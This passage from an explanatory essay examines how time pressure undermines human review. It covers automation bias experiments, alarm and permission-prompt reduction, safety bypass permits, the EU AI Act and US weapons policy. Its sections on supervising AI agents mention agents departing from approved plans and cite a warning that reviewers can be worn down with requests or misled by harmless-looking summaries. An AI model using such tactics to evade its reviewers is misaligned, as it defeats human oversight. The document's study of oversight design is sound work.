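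Some designers have tried to make the screen itself slow people down. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal with one that contained less carbohydrate. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. The researchers compared ordinary suggestions and explanations with three designs that interrupted the habit of accepting them:

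- Participants had to make their own choice before the suggestion appeared.
- The suggestion stayed hidden until they asked for it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds to see it.

Together, these designs led participants to accept fewer wrong suggestions than the ordinary designs did, but participants still accepted some. They tended to like the more protective designs less. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from the interruptions, so the reviewers who most need help may benefit least.

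With a 30-second wait on every request, a supervisor who handles 60 requests an hour would spend half of each hour waiting. The wait is meant to give her time to form her own opinion, but if a proper check takes three minutes, she would still be short of time on every request. A designer could limit the wait to requests where a mistake would do serious harm. If there were six of those an hour, she would spend three minutes of each hour waiting.

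Asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the AI's may not slow them down. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's took no longer overall. They agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, so they relied on it less but not more selectively. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

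The choice of design therefore depends on which mistake matters more. If the machine is much better than the reviewer, making her answer before seeing its advice could do more harm by leading her to reject good advice than it prevents by making her less likely to accept bad advice. If the machine is mediocre and she can check its advice, answering first is probably better. In the alien-medicine experiment, timers also raised the acceptance of bad advice much less when people answered first.

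### Fewer and more informative items

Operators bundle decisions in response to a queue, so the most direct remedy is to remove items that don't need a decision. Whalen and colleagues describe how Boston Medical Center tried this with heart monitors in *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (2014). Many of the alarms on one ward sounded briefly when a patient's heart rate crossed a limit and then reset themselves. Staff silenced many of these minor warnings and upgraded the important ones to alarms that continued until a nurse responded.

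Audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967, or from about one every seven seconds to one a minute. Whalen and colleagues reported no harm from missed heart events, and emergency calls for cardiac arrest halved. However, this was a short pilot on one ward with no comparison ward. Cardiac arrests are also rare enough for their number to halve by chance, so the drop in alarms is much more certain than any effect on patients.

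Like the water supervisor, the Boston staff changed alarm settings, but they first agreed which alarms were useless and then recorded the new limits. If operators keep silencing the same alarm, managers can review the alarm before someone disables it privately.

Software developers can reduce requests in a similar way. A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can reach only certain files and websites, so it needs permission only to reach anything else. Dworken and Weller-Davies of Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that a sandbox cut prompts by 84 per cent within the company. At that rate, a developer would face 32 prompts in a task instead of 200. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take 16 minutes instead of 100, so even a developer three hours from a deadline would have time to do it.

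The remaining prompts would also be more informative. If 2 of the original 200 were dangerous and the sandbox removed only harmless ones, the dangerous share would rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 16. But the company counted only prompts, so its count doesn't show how many harmful actions people caught. An automated check that answers routine requests, like the one that outperformed Anthropic's paid testers, could also shorten the queue.

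Sorting warnings by severity helps people ration their attention. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about dangerous combinations of medicines. One showed all warnings the same way, while the other separated them by severity. Doctors heeded 10 per cent of warnings at the first hospital and 29 per cent at the second. For the most severe warnings, the figures were 34 and 100 per cent, but the second hospital's system did not let doctors proceed past these warnings. For moderate warnings, where doctors had a choice, the figures were again 10 and 29 per cent.

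### Limits, breaks and planted errors

An employer can also limit how many items each person reviews. US law sets such a limit for cervical smears, which laboratory staff examine under a microscope for signs of cancer. In the 1980s, journalists found laboratories that paid staff by the slide and let them rush through large numbers. Under rules that followed a 1988 law, one person may examine at most 100 slides by hand in 24 hours and must take at least eight hours to do so, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide.

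The limit of 100 slides prevents the most rushed reading, but it does not guarantee careful reading, and a laboratory could treat it as a quota. The rules also require a second look at some slides that appear normal. Because the law changed several things at once, the benefit of the limit alone is hard to measure.

Rotation and breaks address tiredness, not short deadlines. EU airport rules normally limit security staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. Staffing one screen continuously therefore takes at least 1.5 people. Staff can do other work during those ten minutes, so the extra cost is less than half a salary.

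Such schedules may achieve less than expected. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial with almost 1.2 million women in English breast screening, where two people read each set of images. In half of the batches, the second reader worked through the cases in reverse order, so that the two readers would be tired on different cases. Readers detected cancer in 0.88 per cent of women with the reversed order and 0.87 per cent without it, and detection did not decline as readers worked through a batch. Tiredness may still matter in longer or more hurried sessions.

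Planting errors for people to find can counter the tendency to miss rare faults. In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that brief practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people searching images stay alert when targets became rare again. The practice mainly made them more willing to report a target, so it also produces more false alarms, which take time to resolve.

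Airports use a version of this called threat image projection. The software inserts a fake weapon into an X-ray image and tells the screener whether they caught it. The EDPS recommends similar exercises for people who supervise automated decisions, but gives no trial results for that use.

### Proposals for supervising AI agents

Many recommendations for AI agents borrow from these older measures, but researchers have tested few of them on agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents gradually weakens the skills that supervision requires. Its proposals, which it does not test experimentally, include a clear list of what an agent may do without approval, enforced breaks, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, and reviewers who do not profit from approving the output.

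One proposal is to let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the reviewer all the changes together. Unlike bundling, this kind of batch review is authorised, and a reviewer may understand ten related edits better together than one at a time. It works only for actions that someone can undo, because reviewing a command after it has deleted a customer database is little help.

Reviewing a plan before the work starts avoids that delay. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual commands. But Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers assume an agent will follow its plan. A developer could approve a safe plan and then stop watching while the agent departs from it. Plan review would be safer if the software compared each action with the approved plan and paused at any important difference, though it could miss some differences.

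The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety research, describes how companies are moving away from having AI agents ask people about every action. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. OpenAI's Operator agent asked users to confirm actions with real consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some tasks.

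These arrangements depend on the software identifying serious actions. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, five of them harmful, and the software refers 20 to a person, including four of the harmful ones. Even a perfect reviewer would miss the fifth harmful action because the software didn't refer it. Bengio and colleagues also cite a warning from Google DeepMind that attackers could tire reviewers with requests, or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

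Mitchell and colleagues would also plant known errors in an agent's output and track how long people spend on each review. Planted errors measure detection directly, but an employer needs a lot of them. If a reviewer catches 20 of 40, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 65 per cent, and at one planted error a day, that test would take 40 working days. Data on review times accumulate faster, but a reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave a window open while doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

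### Temporary bypass permits

Plants sometimes need to bypass (switch off) a safety device, for instance to replace a faulty sensor. Process-safety standards therefore allow bypasses but try to make each one deliberate, visible and short. IEC 61511 is the main international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. Under its 2016 edition, a plant may keep running with a bypassed safety device only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. The standard also calls for written procedures and for keys or passwords on bypass switches.

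In the invented solvent plant, a technician who wants to replace the level sensor would ask for a permit to bypass the interlock that closes the feed valve. The permit states the reason, the time limit and the substitute protection, such as a second operator who watches a separate gauge and can close the valve by hand. An engineer who did not request the bypass approves it. While the interlock is off, everyone can see that from a light on the control panel and an entry in the shift log. When the work ends, the technician restores the interlock, tests it and closes the permit.

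Visible status and time limits matter because people forget to restore what they changed. Suppose a plant needs 50 two-hour bypasses a year and staff forget to end five of them. The total time without protection depends mostly on how soon someone notices those five.

| How a forgotten bypass ends | Hours bypassed per year | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices after two weeks | 1,770 | 20% |
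| The next shift finds it after 12 hours | 150 | 1.7% |
| The system restores the interlock after four hours | 110 | 1.3% |

In this example, a shift check achieves nearly as much as automatic restoration, provided that the incoming shift actually carries it out. Automatic restoration doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but if the interlock reactivates while the sensor is still disassembled, it may shut the feed valve and stop the unit. The system should therefore warn staff before the time runs out, and any extension should require a new approval.

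A second approval adds protection if the approver knows something the requester does not. At Sterigenics, the supervisor with the password shared the technicians' belief that the washes were pointless. A permit form with the question "How much gas remains in the chamber, and how do you know?" might have exposed the mistake, because none of them had measured the gas.

Similar controls can protect software settings. After the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, xAI said it would add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and would publish its prompts so that outsiders could see changes. Publication makes the prompts' status visible, but outsiders can object only after a change takes effect.

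### When a strict control causes workarounds

A permit system also takes time. Suppose the technician needs 20 minutes to replace the sensor, but the permit takes 90 minutes because the engineer works in another building. If the unit must restart within an hour, the technician needs 110 minutes but has only 60, a ratio of 1.8. Without the permit, the ratio is 0.3. Bypassing the interlock with a wire takes a few seconds and will be tempting, especially if the last three permits were approved without a question.

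If the plant adds another signature and permits fall from 50 a year to 20, staff may be bypassing devices less, or they may have stopped asking for permits. A manager can tell which only if the equipment itself logs when a device is off. Plants can also shorten the wait for approval by keeping an approver on call and preparing standard permits for routine repairs, with the substitute protection already worked out.

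In hospitals, awkward safeguards lead to workarounds. Many hospitals require nurses to scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine. Koppel and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, found 15 kinds of workaround in the hospitals they studied. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes to carts or doorframes so they could scan without going to the bedside. The causes included torn or missing wristbands, dead batteries, unreliable wireless connections and emergencies. Hospitals could remove some of these causes with reliable equipment, but not by reminding nurses to follow the rule.

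A safeguard can still be worth having even if people sometimes evade it. Poon and colleagues (2010) observed nurses at a US hospital and found that the error rate in giving medicines, excluding timing errors, was 11.5 per cent without barcode scanning and 6.8 per cent with it.

Making a safeguard harder to bypass can also cause harm when there is a good reason to bypass it. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a computer warning that made it very difficult for doctors to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. When the warning appeared, doctors gave up the second medicine in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent in a group without it. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had to wait for treatment they needed.

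### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as certain systems for hiring, exams, credit and border control. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as of July 2026, requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable the people in charge to "remain aware" of this tendency, to ignore or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system safely.

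A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which include some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. If a type of system was already on the market before the relevant date, providers may keep selling it without new obligations unless they significantly change its design.

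The delay is partly due to missing technical standards for how providers can comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the requested standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by then.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act requires the provider, who builds the system, to make people aware of automation bias. But the bias also depends on workload, training and working conditions, which the organisation using the system controls. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice, and argue that it should require measures that reduce the bias. A regulator would also find a breach hard to prove, because a single wrong decision does not establish bias and many decisions have no agreed right answer.

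Suppose the water company's ranking software counted as high-risk. Its provider could add an on-screen warning, "You may be relying on this ranking too much", but the supervisor would still receive 60 requests an hour and have time to check only 20.

The Act sets no minimum review time and no limit on items per reviewer. A lawyer could argue that people with a few seconds per decision cannot oversee a system "effectively". Organisations that use high-risk AI must also give their overseers the necessary support, which might include time. Until a court or a technical standard settles the point, an organisation with an overloaded reviewer can claim to comply.

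### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The EU Act does not cover AI systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the defence department reissued on 25 January 2023, according to The Cove, an Australian Army publication. The Pentagon says the directive aims to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force.

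Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. The wording gives commanders useful flexibility, since a crew facing a missile cannot deliberate like a team planning a strike on a building, but it makes the requirement hard to fail. The directive sets no minimum time for judgement. The crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute and made its own decision to fire, so an official could say that it had exercised judgement.

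The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover software such as Maven, which proposes and ranks targets but does not fire. The warnings bypassed before the Minab strike concerned a database and a target list, so a rule about weapon design would probably not have applied to them. Central Command later changed its targeting reviews separately from the directive.

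The US rules may change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would make the human-judgement requirement law and extend it to military AI. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The requirement could then cover targeting software, but the quoted wording still sets no minimum time for a decision.

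### What would a rule about time require?

The 2025 EDPS briefing addresses time more directly than the EU Act or the US directive. It advises organisations to give reviewers enough time, which varies with the decision. A person can quickly confirm that an image shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. EDPS also recommends stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours. It cites content moderators who must judge distressing material within seconds, often without mental health support.

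The briefing is advice rather than law, and it does not specify how many minutes are sufficient. It also warns that time is not enough if staff lack the authority to disagree. In Poland, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups between 2014 and 2019, and employment advisers could override it. The advisers had excessive workloads, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A lighter workload would not have helped advisers whose managers prohibited them from changing the result.

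For high-volume work, EDPS accepts that people may have to review a sample of decisions instead of all of them. Sampling makes the shortage of time explicit and lets reviewers examine each sampled case properly, but the other cases take effect without human review. EDPS therefore recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

A single legal limit, such as 100 smears, suits work where every item takes about the same time. It would suit target lists or permission prompts poorly, because one item may need ten seconds and the next an hour. A regulator could instead require each organisation to time a sample of proper checks and show that its reviewers have enough time for the expected load. The water company would have to report that a check takes three minutes and that 60 requests arrive in a busy hour. It could then hire two more reviewers, remove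 40 requests that need no decision, or admit that it checks only a third of the requests.
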